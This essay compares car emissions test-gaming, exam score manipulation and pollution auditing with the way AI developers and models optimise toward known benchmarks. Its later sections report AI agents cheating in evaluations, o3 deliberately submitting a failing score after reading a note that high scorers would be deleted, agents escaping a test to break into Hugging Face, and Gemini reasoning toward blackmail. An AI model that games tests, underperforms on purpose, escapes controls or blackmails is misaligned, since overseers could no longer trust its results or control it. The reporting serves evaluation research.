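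A manufacturer cannot store a test's speed schedule if nobody has published it. American penalties are also high enough that even a small chance of detection matters, and Lazear's speeding model favours secrecy in that situation. The deterrent lasts only as long as the agency keeps testing and varying the conditions.

### Europe's road tests

Since September 2017, new car models in Europe have had to pass a road test called Real Driving Emissions as well as a laboratory test. Portable analysers attached to the exhaust measure emissions during a trip of 90 to 120 minutes, split roughly equally between town streets, country roads and motorways. Traffic and hills make every trip different, so software could not recognise this test by comparing the drive with a pair of stored curves, as Volkswagen's software did with the older tests.

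The road limit is the laboratory limit multiplied by a "conformity factor", which the European Commission has lowered twice. For diesels, the laboratory limit is 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre under Euro 6, the emission standard introduced in 2014. The table shows how the factor affects their road limit.

| New models from | Conformity factor | NOx allowed on the road |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
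| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

The Commission defended the margin as an allowance for errors in portable equipment, though the first factor also gave manufacturers time to redesign their engines. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, arguing that the Commission had no power to relax a limit set by legislators. A lower EU court agreed in 2018, but the CJEU overturned that judgment in 2022 because the cities had no right to bring the case.

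Diesel cars did become cleaner after the road test was introduced. In 2017 the ICCT estimated that Euro 6 diesels from before the test emitted about 4.5 times the NOx limit in real driving. Two years later the German motoring club ADAC reported that diesels approved under the new rules emitted 76% less NOx than earlier Euro 6 models. A cut of that size would bring the ICCT's average down to roughly the legal limit, although the two organisations tested different cars. Because ADAC runs its own tests, its result is also some evidence that the improvement extended beyond the official road test.

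The road test still has published boundaries. Under the original rules, a trip counted only if the temperature was between −7 and 35 °C, the altitude was no higher than 1,300 metres and the driver did not accelerate too hard. Below 0 °C, above 30 °C or above 700 metres, the tester divided the emissions by 1.6. A diesel that emitted 180 mg/km at −5 °C therefore counted as emitting 112, just within the limit for 2020.

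A manufacturer could still weaken the emission controls at −10 °C without failing the approval test, although the law on defeat devices might forbid it. But the road test covers far more of what drivers do than the NEDC, which was run at 20 to 30 °C on a single speed schedule. Manufacturers therefore have much less to gain from making cars behave differently under the tested conditions.

### Screening the older diesels

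None of this cleaned up cars already on the road. In January 2017 the European Commission advised national authorities to look for defeat devices by making small changes to the official test, then larger ones, and by adding surprise tests. If a modest change in temperature or starting conditions causes a large jump in NOx, authorities have grounds to ask the manufacturer for an explanation. California's engineers had used the same idea on Volkswagen's cars when they repeated one section of the official cycle.

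In 2023 the ICCT applied a similar method to existing test results for diesels sold before the road test became compulsory. At least 77% of the tests exceeded the thresholds above which it considered a defeat device likely. Such screening measures a car's emissions, not its designers' intentions, so how much it proves depends on whether a court applies the CJEU's reading of the law or the London High Court's. A high result is a good reason to demand the software and an explanation. Regulators can keep using the method as long as manufacturers don't know which variations to expect.

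### A new laboratory test for fuel

The WLTP closed many of the gaps that manufacturers had used in the NEDC. Its cycle is longer and reaches 131 km/h, the test weight accounts for optional equipment, and the results are corrected for stored electricity that the car draws from its battery during the test.

The switch from NEDC to WLTP immediately narrowed the gap between official and real CO2 emissions. For cars registered in 2018, Díaz and colleagues found that real emissions exceeded the NEDC figures by 30% but the WLTP figures by only about 8%. Both comparisons use road data from the drivers' website Spritmonitor.de, so a change in data source doesn't explain the drop.

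The gap on that website then grew to about 12% for cars registered in 2023 and seems to have levelled off in 2024. It grew by less than one percentage point a year from 2018 to 2023, compared with more than two a year under the NEDC from 2001 to 2016. Most of the improvement has therefore lasted at least six years, though a small part was probably never real.

### When manufacturers wanted a worse result

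In July 2018 the European Commission reported that manufacturers were declaring WLTP emissions about 4.5% higher, on average, than those they measured. It also found signs that some had tested cars with the stop-start system switched off or with a partly discharged battery, the reverse of what they had done under the NEDC.

Manufacturers had a reason to declare higher CO2 emissions than they measured, because the EU planned to set its 2025 and 2030 targets as percentage cuts from a baseline based on early WLTP results. Suppose a manufacturer's cars emit 100 g/km in the test but it declares 104.5. A required cut of 15% then gives a target of 88.8 instead of 85, so the manufacturer needs a real cut of only about 11%. The test rules limited how far a manufacturer could understate a car's emissions but did little to limit overstatement, since nobody had expected it.

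The EU changed the calculation before the targets took effect, basing the starting point on measured emissions instead of declared ones. This repair was easy because the measured figures already existed and no manufacturer had yet planned around the inflated target.

Inflated figures also make the WLTP look slightly better than it was. If makers overstated emissions in 2018, the gap for that year looks too small, and some of its later growth came from the overstatement ending.

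### Fuel meters in millions of cars

Since 2021 the EU has required new cars with engines to carry a device that records their lifetime fuel use and distance travelled. Garages read it during repairs, and since 2023 inspectors have also read it at periodic inspections if the owner agrees. Some cars send the data directly to the manufacturer. The device makes it possible to check each car's fuel use without choosing a test route or hiring a driver.

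Díaz and colleagues started with 12.5 million records for cars registered from 2021 to 2023. They removed incomplete and implausible entries and kept one record per car, which left about 7.8 million. The table shows how far real CO2 emissions exceeded the WLTP figures. "Combustion cars" here includes non-plug-in hybrids.

| Year of registration | Gap, combustion cars | Gap, plug-in hybrids | Share of new combustion cars covered | Share of new plug-ins covered |
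|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% | 41% | 54% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% | 32% | 38% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% | 13% | 16% |

A gap of 401% means the average plug-in emitted five times its official figure. For combustion cars, the gap is 5 to 7 percentage points larger in the meter data than in Spritmonitor.de's data, probably because the meter data include company cars.

The rise from 18% to 19% is too small to tell us much. The 2023 sample is the smallest, and it may contain too many expensive models that send their data wirelessly. Without adjusting for how many cars of each type people bought, the 2023 gap is nearly 23%. The differences between makes are larger and more stable, with average gaps ranging from 9% at Toyota to 26% at Renault and Fiat. All makes face the same test, so the gap evidently still depends on what a manufacturer builds, who buys it and how the manufacturer prepares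 for the test.

All of the published data come from manufacturers, which is another limitation. National authorities have collected readings since 2023, but the EU has not yet published any of these. A manufacturer must show that its meters are accurate when it applies for approval, so even this audit relies partly on an approval test.

### How much did emissions fall?

Official average emissions of new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, from 147 to 106 g/km. Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by only 15%. Excluding battery-electric and other zero-emission cars, the official figure fell by 16%, but estimated real emissions fell by only 1%.

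Much of the 16% came from plug-in hybrids. Their official average was 28 g/km in 2023, and they made up about a tenth of sales of cars with engines, so they lowered the official average for those cars by around 10 g/km.

The real fall was probably somewhat larger than the estimate. Díaz and colleagues had to rely on Spritmonitor.de for combustion cars registered in 2018, but used the meters, which show higher emissions, for cars registered from 2021 onwards. This change of source hides some of the improvement. If the 2018 estimate is about 5% too low, real emissions fell by 19%. If manufacturers also overstated all their 2018 figures by 4.5%, the official fall shrinks to 25%. These rough adjustments narrow the difference between the official and real reductions from 13 percentage points to about 6.

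### The assumption behind plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid runs mainly on electricity until its battery is nearly empty and then mostly on fuel. The laboratory measures both ways of driving, but it cannot measure how often the owner will charge the car. Regulators therefore assume a share of the distance that the car covers in its electric mode, which they call the utility factor. The pseudonymous analyst LeRaffl (2026), in *Good on Paper*, gives the calculation, which amounts to

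official CO2 = U × B + (1 − U) × E

where U is the utility factor, B is the CO2 per kilometre in battery mode and E is the CO2 per kilometre in engine mode. A car that emits nothing on the battery and 160 g/km on petrol gets a figure of 40 if regulators assume that it drives 75% of its distance on electricity, and 120 if they assume 25%.

Regulators assumed that plug-in hybrids would do a far larger share of their driving on electricity than they do. A main reason for the error, according to a Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News, *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026), is that owners charge less often than the rules assume. A manufacturer can therefore measure both modes honestly, without a timer, hidden software or special tyres, and still receive an official figure several times too low, so the plug-in gap comes mostly from the regulator's error rather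 than from tuning.

The assumption still affects what manufacturers build. The utility factor comes from a published curve that rises with a car's electric range, so a bigger battery lowers the official figure even if the owner never plugs the car in. Mercedes, the largest seller of plug-ins in the data, had a gap of 614% in 2023, up from 329% two years earlier. It also made nearly all the diesel plug-ins, whose average gap reached 736%.

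The newest figures come from Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, which analysed EU data from 220,000 plug-ins registered in 2024. These cars averaged 145 g/km on the road and 24 g/km in official tests. Their official emissions were 15% lower than those of plug-ins registered a year earlier, but their real emissions were 5% higher. Ordinary combustion cars emitted 169 g/km on the road, only 24 g/km more than the plug-ins.

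### One correction made and one postponed

The EU decided to lower the assumed electric share in two steps. The first took effect for new models in January 2025, and the second was due for new models on 29 November 2026 and for other new cars a year later. The table applies the official curves to an invented car that has an electric range of 80 km and emits 160 g/km on petrol and nothing on the battery.

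| Version of the curve | Assumed electric share | Official CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | about 87% | 22 g/km |
| From 2025 | about 59% | 66 g/km |
| Due from 29 November 2026 | about 38% | 99 g/km |

A manufacturer that exceeds its CO2 target pays €95 per excess gram per kilometre for every new car it registers, under the regulation published on EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's legal database. For a manufacturer already at its limit, the change from 66 to 99 g/km would add more than €3,000 in penalties for each such plug-in sold.

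On 28 November, the day before the second step was due, the European Commission proposed to postpone it until 1 January 2030 for plug-ins with an electric range of at least 80 km. The change would apply retroactively from 29 November. The Commission said the delay would give manufacturers temporary flexibility and encourage longer ranges. It also said that from 2030 it would regularly update the utility factor using real-world data.

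The proposal still has to go through the EU's adoption process, according to *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030* (Potter, 2026), although the headline implies that the freeze is settled. A committee of national representatives is due to vote on 8 December, according to LeRaffl, and member states or the European Parliament can still object.

ACEA, the European car makers' association, had asked the EU to cancel the second step. T&E reports that manufacturers say plug-ins have improved since 2023. Volkswagen and others also want more flexible targets because Chinese rivals are selling cheaper electric cars and hybrids. Germany's car industry association welcomed the postponement because it helps suppliers. But the industry still wants a permanent solution, according to the Austrian paper Heute's *EU lockert Vorgaben für Plug-in-Hybride* (2026). The proposal came three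 weeks after the European Parliament voted to soften the EU's 2035 emissions targets, according to Euronews' *MEPs back further weakening of 2035 car emissions targets* (2026).

T&E replies that the first correction worked without harming European manufacturers. According to T&E's *Still smoking* (2026), longer electric ranges offset three quarters of the rise in official emissions for models that manufacturers upgraded after the 2025 change. T&E sees this as a sign that a stricter rule leads to better cars.

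That conclusion is premature, because a longer range reduces real emissions only if drivers use it. In the same report, T&E attributes the widening gap for 2024 cars largely to heavier, more powerful, longer-range models with electric motors that are too weak. Part of manufacturers' response to the 2025 correction may be to extend range to get a lower official emissions figure under the new curve, as they did under the old one. Road data for cars registered in 2025 should help settle the question.

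Peter Mock, the ICCT's director for Europe, said in New Energy World in June 2026 that official figures remained inaccurate even after the 2025 correction. The official average of 24 g/km would have to rise sixfold to match emissions on the road, but the first correction only triples the figure for the invented car in the table. The road data showed the error clearly, but each correction required another political decision, which manufacturers had strong reasons to oppose.

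### Penalties based on the road

A regulator could avoid repeated negotiations by letting the road data adjust the official figures automatically. EU law requires the Commission to publish a method for doing this, and an assessment of whether it is feasible, by 31 December 2026. The mechanism would adjust each manufacturer's average emissions from 2030, but only if the EU passes further legislation.

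Suppose a manufacturer's official average is 100 g/km and the gap between its official and real-world emissions grows from 18% to 20%. The manufacturer would then have to meet its target with an adjusted figure of 101.7 g/km, which is 100 multiplied by 1.20/1.18. A manufacturer that improved its laboratory results without improving its cars would therefore not benefit for long. The original 18% gap would remain, because the law aims only to stop the gap from growing.

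Díaz and colleagues want the mechanism to start as early as 2027, since the data already exist. Manufacturers could fairly object that they would have to pay when customers drive fast or never charge their cars. The meter readings would also carry high stakes, so the meters would need protection from the same pressures as the laboratory test.

The EU already corrects some CO2 figures after cars are sold. Approval authorities must check whether the emissions of cars in use match the official figures, and look for any strategy that artificially improves a car's test results. Sweden's transport authority found that one family of vehicles exceeded its official figures by 6 g/km. The manufacturer did not appeal, and in July 2026 *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1907* (2026) added 6 g/km to the CO2 figure for every car of that family registered in 2024. The correction covered one family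 from one manufacturer, but it gives manufacturers a financial reason not to understate emissions at approval.

Euro 7, the next emission standard, began to apply to new car models on 29 November 2026. It requires cars to send their fuel data wirelessly to the manufacturer, so from 2027 the readings should arrive sooner and more often. Battery-electric cars are exempt at first, which Díaz and colleagues want to change. Euro 7 also adds on-board monitoring of exhaust emissions. The Commission had proposed stricter pollution limits too, but manufacturers objected to the cost. Legislators largely kept the Euro 6 exhaust limits for cars, so the new standard may do more to improve measurement than to improve engines.

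### Audit questions inside a school test

Schools have no equivalent of a car's fuel meter, and NAEP, the usual audit test, doesn't produce results for individual schools. In *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (2010), Daniel Koretz and Anton Béguin proposed putting audit questions into the high-stakes test itself. These questions would cover the same standards as the ordinary ones but avoid the features that recur from year to year.

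For example, if the ordinary questions on Pythagoras's theorem always use triangles with whole-number sides, an audit question could use a triangle whose sides are not whole numbers. Pupils who understand the theorem should be able to answer both. If a school's results improve on the ordinary questions but much less on the audit questions, the school has probably been teaching to the test.

Mixing audit questions into the test answers two common objections to NAEP as an audit. Pupils don't know which questions are the audit, so they have no reason to try less hard on them, and both sets of questions cover the same content standards. This method could also identify individual schools with inflated scores. However, an audit question reused every year becomes an ordinary test question, so examiners would have to keep writing new ones and checking that they are not simply harder.

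Koretz, Jennings and colleagues reported on the first three trials in 2016, in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*. They found signs of inflation that varied between schools and groups of pupils, but the trials had serious practical limitations. The trials show that the method can measure inflation. Nobody has yet shown that it changes how teachers teach, and it would probably do so only if schools knew a poor audit result would count against them.

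### Who marks the exam?

New York repaired its exit exams, the Regents, without changing the questions. Thomas Dee, Will Dobbie and colleagues studied the repair in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (2019). They plotted how many pupils received each score and found far too few just below the pass mark and far too many exactly on it. Honest marking should produce a smooth curve, so the size of the irregularity indicates how many scores the markers had raised.

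The state had unintentionally encouraged this by requiring schools to mark mathematics and science papers a second time if they fell just short of a pass. The rule gave teachers a reason to reopen the papers and a list of pupils to help. Ending this second marking in 2011 stopped most of the manipulation. The state then stopped teachers from marking their own pupils' papers, and New York City sent papers to teachers from other schools. After that, the irregularity disappeared.

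Teachers at other schools also knew the pass mark and could see which papers fell short, but they were not marking their own pupils' work. The repair should last as long as the marking rules do, because it removed the markers' motive to inflate scores and not just one technique for doing so. It cannot reduce teaching to the test, which raises scores before anyone marks a paper.

Dee and colleagues estimate that a raised score had increased a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, so honest marking left some pupils without a diploma. But a raised score had also reduced the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10 points, perhaps because schools moved pupils on before they had mastered the basics.

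### Auditors who do not depend on the factory

The strongest evidence about who should run a test comes from another experiment in Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting factories to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the customer.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly selected about half of 473 factories for a new system, which made several changes together:

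- The regulator assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards, without telling the auditor which ones they would check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

The repeated measurements also showed that 59% of factories exceeded the limit for particles, while auditors working under the old system had reported 7%. Many of those auditors' readings were just below the limit, like the exam scores just above New York's pass mark.

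Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some firms audited under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives, not from choosing more honest auditors. The factories then reduced their pollution, which a more accurate test does not guarantee, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones.

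The experiment lasted two years and introduced all its changes at once, so it cannot show which change mattered most or whether auditors and factories would eventually find ways around them. The reform would probably work less well without the random checks, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee doesn't need to please the factory to get paid, but might still invent readings to save work, or take a bribe. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors as its regular policy in 2015.

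In January 2016 the European Commission proposed a similar change for cars that would end the direct financial link between manufacturers and the laboratories that test their vehicles for approval. The law adopted in 2018 instead relies mainly on regular audits of the laboratories, along with tests of cars already on sale.

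## Do AI developers and AI models optimise toward known tests?

AI developers and AI models both optimise toward known tests, though the effect on scores varies greatly from one test to another. Developers have trained models on material close to published tests, and some have privately tried many versions of a model and published only the best result. Models sometimes take forbidden shortcuts in tests, and often recognise that they are being tested. Car software does only what engineers wrote, but an AI developer can prepare for a known test honestly and still end up with a model that games it.

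### Test answers in the training data

Contamination means that a model's training data contained questions or answers from the test. This can happen without bad intent, because developers train on vast amounts of text and code from the internet, and people post tests there.

The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports in 12 open-source projects. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original programmers' fix or exact details of the problem. Gemini did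 this for one problem when given only its identification number.

Many of the problems were also faulty. Software engineers reviewed 138 that an earlier model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Often the hidden tests required something that wasn't in the problem description, such as a function with a particular name. A model that passes such a test may well have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them it recalled a detail from the software's release notes. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much of that rise came from contamination.

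OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, having found fewer and milder signs of contamination on it. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

A leaked answer does not always help much. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) examined models whose training data included different numbers of copies of a mathematics test, and found that adding fresh data diluted the leaked material and weakened its effect. The models in that comparison had only 34 to 93 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the result is a loose guide to models thousands of times larger.

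### Practising the kind of task in the test

A developer can keep every test question out of the training data and still give the model a lot of practice on similar ones, much as a teacher coaches pupils in the format of an exam. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*.

Researchers compared 56 models on two popular benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They separated models released before November 2023 from later ones, because developers began around then to report practices such as adding question-and-answer material to the main training data. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, the newer ones scored much higher.

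The researchers then trained every model further on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests and 600,000 mathematics problems. After this training, the newer models no longer scored higher than the older ones.

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before practice | Lead after practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |

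Neither of the remaining leads was statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the practice than newer ones, and some went from random guessing to much better scores.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created such a lead by giving the practice to copies of the older models, which then beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Giving both groups further practice removed the difference again.

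Another experiment used two tests that do not normally show the model the possible answers. The newer models had no significant lead on them until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. Leaked answers should have helped with either format, so the newer models had more likely become better at multiple-choice questions in general.

These results suggest that most of the newer models' advantage at a given amount of training computation was specific to the kind of test. The older models' low scores were also misleading, because the unfamiliar format concealed some of their knowledge. The results are still consistent with progress in AI, since the comparison holds computation constant and larger models scored higher.

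Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found a similar pattern in models tuned for mathematical reasoning. Versions of one 7-billion-parameter model had reported scores averaging 27 points above the untuned original. The researchers gave every version one worked example, then trained it on the test questions without their answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gave most often.

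The 27-point lead almost disappeared. The main exception was a version trained on the output of a much stronger model, which stayed ahead, so some tuning did teach lasting skills. But the practice also teaches mathematics, so the original model may have quickly learned what the tuned versions already knew. In that case, their lead was real but took little training to acquire. To check that the models had not just adapted to particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained them on half of one test and scored them on the other half. The two scores were nearly the same.

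### Picking the best of 27 versions

On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. A statistical formula turns the votes into a score for each model. Visitors bring new questions every day, so a developer cannot train on a fixed list of answers.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena also let some companies test several unreleased versions in private and publish only the score they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions as it prepared to release Llama 4, and Google tested ten. The paper found none from academic laboratories.

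This raises scores even if the versions are identical, because every score depends partly on luck. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. If luck gives scores a standard deviation of 10 points, a company that submits 27 identical models can expect the best to score about 20 points too high. The American government similarly accused Hyundai and Kia of selecting favourable coast-down runs.

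Companies would normally submit versions that differ, which increases the gain. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. Part of such a difference may be real, since voters may like one version's answers better. The paper also includes a simulation of the effect, but a summary reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while the main text reports about 50 points from 20.

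A company that takes part also receives questions from the site's visitors, which it can train on. When the researchers raised the share of this material in a model's tuning data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks, so most of the gain was specific to that test.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They began the study after noticing that visitors saw one of their models unusually rarely. They disclose this, and the experiment with two identical models does not depend on anyone's view of the site's fairness.

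### What happens on fresh questions?

Researchers worried about overused tests long before chatbots. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, had been the main test of image recognition for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new version of it for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took 10,000 other photographs from the same website and a similar period as the originals, and gave the labellers the original instructions.

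Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, which looks like severe inflation. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and scores on the two versions followed a simple line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

By this formula, a model that improves from 70% to 80% on the old photographs improves from 57.5% to 68.6% on the new ones. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old photographs, later improvements should have been smaller on the new set, but they were slightly larger. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate photographs, the models scored almost as well as they had on the old ones.

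A lower score on a fresh test is therefore weak evidence of gaming by itself. Comparing gains on the known and fresh tests, as researchers did with Kentucky's state test and NAEP, is more informative. But the ImageNet results are only partly reassuring about current models, because developers now choose their training data from much of the internet and have many more ways to prepare for a test.

Comparisons on models from 2026 give mixed results. *GIM* (2026) compared 47 model configurations on the public and private questions of one benchmark. Scores on the two sets correlated at about 0.97, and no model did conspicuously better on the public questions. But the benchmark is new, so its public questions had probably had little time to enter training data. The private questions are also the same kind as the public ones, so practice on that kind of task would raise both scores. A parallel form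 likewise failed to reveal score inflation in the American district that changed its test.

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) checked for memorisation by asking Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to fill in a missing part of a test question that nobody could work out from the rest. All three succeeded much less often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks. They had apparently memorised parts of the older tests, though this does not show how much that raised their scores.

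AI models sometimes score very highly on new problems. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96.7 on the 2026 American mathematical olympiad, compared with 69.3 for its predecessor. The competition opened on 21 March, after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have seen the answers. Practice with earlier olympiads presumably helped, as it helps human competitors.

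### Models that break the rules of a test

Current models often work as agents, using tools and taking many steps to complete a task. An agent can search for a test's answers or interfere with its scoring, which a model that only answers questions cannot do.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied cheating by AI models in July 2026. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task, whether or not the model intends to deceive. In the tests, models had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. They were allowed to hack only within set limits, and nobody had prompted them to cheat.

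A second AI model read the record of each run and marked any violations. AISI refined this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases that people had identified. The monitor can still miss violations, so the rates are minimum estimates. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the figures for each model, based on 475 runs.

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
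|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with model capability. In one run, a configuration error made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

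The models' own accounts of the cheating were unreliable. When the researchers asked about it, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, perhaps in some cases because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often did not mention it. All five models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the tasks required hacking, so the rates may not apply to other models or tasks.

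The table counts attempts, most of which may not have helped the model. AISI also reviews its published capability results by hand and knows of no successful cheating in them. Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the American standards institute, searched their centre's older test records for successful cheating. In an account from late 2025, they distinguish between finding a solution the model should not have had access to, for instance on the internet, and satisfying the automatic scoring without doing the intended task.

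The two kinds together accounted for successful solutions in at least 0.3% of the records for each of two public benchmarks, and in 4.8% of the records for an internal cybersecurity test. In the cybersecurity test, the task was to exploit a particular weakness in a server, but the models crashed the server instead, which was scored as a success.

The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat in scenarios that imitate ordinary work. Gray Swan writes the scenarios itself and keeps them private. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the tracker has 25 scenarios and runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table combines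 rates from the tracker's front page with several from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
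| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The British and Gray Swan rates are not comparable because their tasks and definitions of cheating differ. OpenAI's models had low cheating rates in December, but earlier, in July, a group of its agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, as InternetUA also reports.

### Too high a score, or too low

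Volkswagen's software hid a fault, whereas a model that cheats in a test of ability usually appears more capable than it is, and the error can be very large. METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon" for software tasks, which is roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

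| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the test's reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats.

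The danger of an inflated score depends on what the test is for. Overestimating a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack makes testers too cautious, but overestimating its ability to do security research leads a company to rely on it for work it cannot do.

Counting every shortcut as a failure can make a model look weaker than it is, because it might have solved the problem without the shortcut. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 11 answers by unintended routes on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still got eight right, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

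A model may also hide an ability, which is closer to what Volkswagen's cars did. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety testing group, in which OpenAI's o3 model took a chemistry test after reading a planted note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score. The experiment shows that a model can do this without being told to protect itself. But the researchers built the situation to provoke this behaviour, so the result is weak evidence of how often it happens.

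### Does a model know when it is in a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. AISI tested Claude Opus 4.6 for its system card, the report Anthropic published with the model. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. According to O'Brien, it disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

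For several later models, Anthropic has reported a measure of awareness based on the model's internal activity. An AI judge scores each test record from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a specific choice. The share of records scoring 6 or more was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* by the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026). These rates are lower than the 80% for Opus 4.6 partly because the measure is narrower.

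According to the same article, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no indication of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A rate of 43% could mean that the model hid serious misconduct or that it merely phrased some answers more carefully. For an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that awareness had risen significantly but had so far affected behaviour only modestly.

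A model's written comments about being tested are a poor guide to what it has noticed. Anthropic found that another of its models, Mythos 5, was sometimes aware of being tested without saying so. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 had. GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised them without mentioning it.

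Most people assume that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, and some evidence from Anthropic's Claude Opus models supports this. They misbehaved less often when they mentioned being tested, and more often when researchers altered their internal activity to reduce such remarks. A Google DeepMind team found a less clear pattern in Gemini. The team ran it through three sets of scenarios designed to elicit unethical actions, such as falsifying patient records before an audit. An AI judge then checked how the model's reasoning described each scenario.

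Overall, Gemini's rate of unethical behaviour was hardly lower when it clearly recognised that a situation was artificial. It acted unethically less often than usual when it took the situation for a trap or a safety test, but more often when it thought it was in a puzzle or role-play. In one scenario about an AI that is about to be deleted, it treated the contrived details as clues and concluded that the "solution" was blackmail.

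The team chose these scenarios because Gemini's results on them were striking, and they found an association but did not prove causation. Even so, a recognisable test may overstate or understate how badly a model behaves in real use, whereas an emissions test that a car recognised could only understate the car's emissions.

### How far the comparison with a defeat device goes

The comparison with Volkswagen's cars fits best when a model recognises a safety test and behaves better only during the test. A second laboratory that repeats the same test will probably get the same reassuring result, as it would with the cars.

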